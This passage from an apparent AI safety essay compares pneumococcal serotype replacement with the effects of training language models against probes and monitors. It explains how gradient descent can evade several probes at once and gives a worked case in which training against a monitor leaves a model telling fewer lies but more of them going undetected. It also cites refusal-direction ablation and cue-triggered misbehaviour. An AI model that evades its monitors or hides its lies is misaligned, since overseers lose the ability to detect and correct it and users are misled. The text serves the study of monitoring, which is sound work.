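Here Δθ is the change in a system's parameters, f is the force driving it, M determines how the system responds to that force, b is a bias and ξ is random noise. The two processes differ in what each term contains. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) tested a closer match in a network with 90 weights. On average, small random mutations followed by selection changed the weights in the same way as gradient descent, and the match improved as the mutations became smaller.

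In that experiment, however, the counterpart of an organism is a complete set of weights. Directions within one network are more like parts of a single organism than like rival strains. Pneumococcal strains have separate genomes, so suppressing one doesn't change another's genes, whereas directions in a network depend on many of the same weights. Training against one direction may therefore strengthen, weaken or alter another, and may also affect abilities the developer wants to keep. So we can't assume that anything inside the model corresponds to strains competing for hosts.

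The two processes also find alternatives differently. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as a form of selection, but compares it to selective breeding because the gradient biases which variations appear. *Genes did misalignment first*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that gradient descent, unlike natural selection, estimates which small change will help. It considers recombination, the mixing of genes from different individuals, an even bigger difference. A pneumococcus can acquire another strain's capsule genes, but a model in ordinary training does not acquire parts of another model.

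### Does wider coverage protect a model?

Rella, Kulikova and colleagues modelled vaccines against a pathogen with several epitopes, the sites that immunity targets, and found that a vaccine against only one epitope did not prevent escape. More targets should help, on Kennedy and Read's account, because a pathogen rarely has several escape mutations at once.

Gradient descent can evade several probes together without such a coincidence. Suppose an activation is at (2, 2, 2), and each of three frozen probes penalises a different coordinate until it falls to −1. If nothing else constrains the activation, the gradient lowers all three coordinates at once, so evading three probes takes no more steps than evading one.

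This may help explain why, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, 16 frozen probes worked no better than one. The 16 probes also had curved boundaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more probes.

Wider coverage did help in BLOCK-EM, which targeted features that could change the behaviour when steered. A further one-epoch test blocked 42 features drawn from several sources. Misalignment fell by at least 95% on average across six domains, and performance on the trained tasks improved. Adding targets probably helps most when the behaviour depends on them. If a model can change a probe's output without changing its own behaviour, more probes of the same kind may add little.

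Relying on a single target can also make a defence fragile. When researchers deleted the directions behind refusals from the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The same procedure changed the scores of models trained against updated probes by no more than 0.07. But those models rarely refused explicitly, so there was little refusal behaviour for the procedure to remove.

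### Could replacement still leave less harm?

Invasive pneumococcal disease roughly halved among young children despite replacement, largely because the vaccine targeted the serotypes that caused the most disease. Developers may likewise suppress the worst behaviours first, in which case whatever replaces them could do less damage. Evidence of replacement would therefore not by itself show that suppression had failed.

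This argument applies when one behaviour replaces another, but not when the same behaviour is displaced to a different internal direction. For example, a lie about a drug's safe dose is just as dangerous whichever direction produces it.

Displacement could even increase harm by making the behaviour harder to catch. A rough measure is

harm = number of occurrences × share that nobody catches × average damage

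Suppose a model tells 100 lies a day and a monitor catches 90% of them, so 10 reach users. After training against the monitor, the model tells 40 lies a day, but the monitor catches only 10% of them, so 36 reach users. The model lies 60% less, but 3.6 times as many lies reach users. Non-vaccine serotypes don't escape detection in this way, because hospital tests can find pneumococcus in a patient's blood whether or not the vaccine covers its serotype.

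Laboratories can also identify serotypes that no vaccine targets, so Feikin's group could compare the fall in one kind of disease with the rise in another. Developers can't count all misbehaviour in this way. A sparse autoencoder provides a partial catalogue of features, but it can miss rare ones, and a behaviour that nobody has labelled may have no test at all. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* concerns misbehaviour that somebody has already observed. He, Jiang and colleagues trained some models to misbehave only in response to a specific cue, and others to misbehave more generally, to study how well developers can suppress the behaviour.

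To support a claim like the one about pneumococcus, researchers would need to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the penalty and one without. This direct comparison is an advantage over vaccine research, which usually has to estimate what would have happened without the vaccine. The researchers would then need to compare how often each copy misbehaved, how serious the results were and how much the monitors missed. They would need open-ended reviews of real use as well as tests for listed traits, since the replacement might not be on the list. To show that replacement had occurred, they would also need to measure how much each copy relied on the uncovered directions.

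The comparison would have to continue through further training, because vaccine surveillance in the first year missed most of the replacement and BLOCK-EM looked successful after one epoch. BLOCK-EM measured how often answers were misaligned but not how harmful they could be, so its results don't show whether the misaligned answers that returned were milder or worse.
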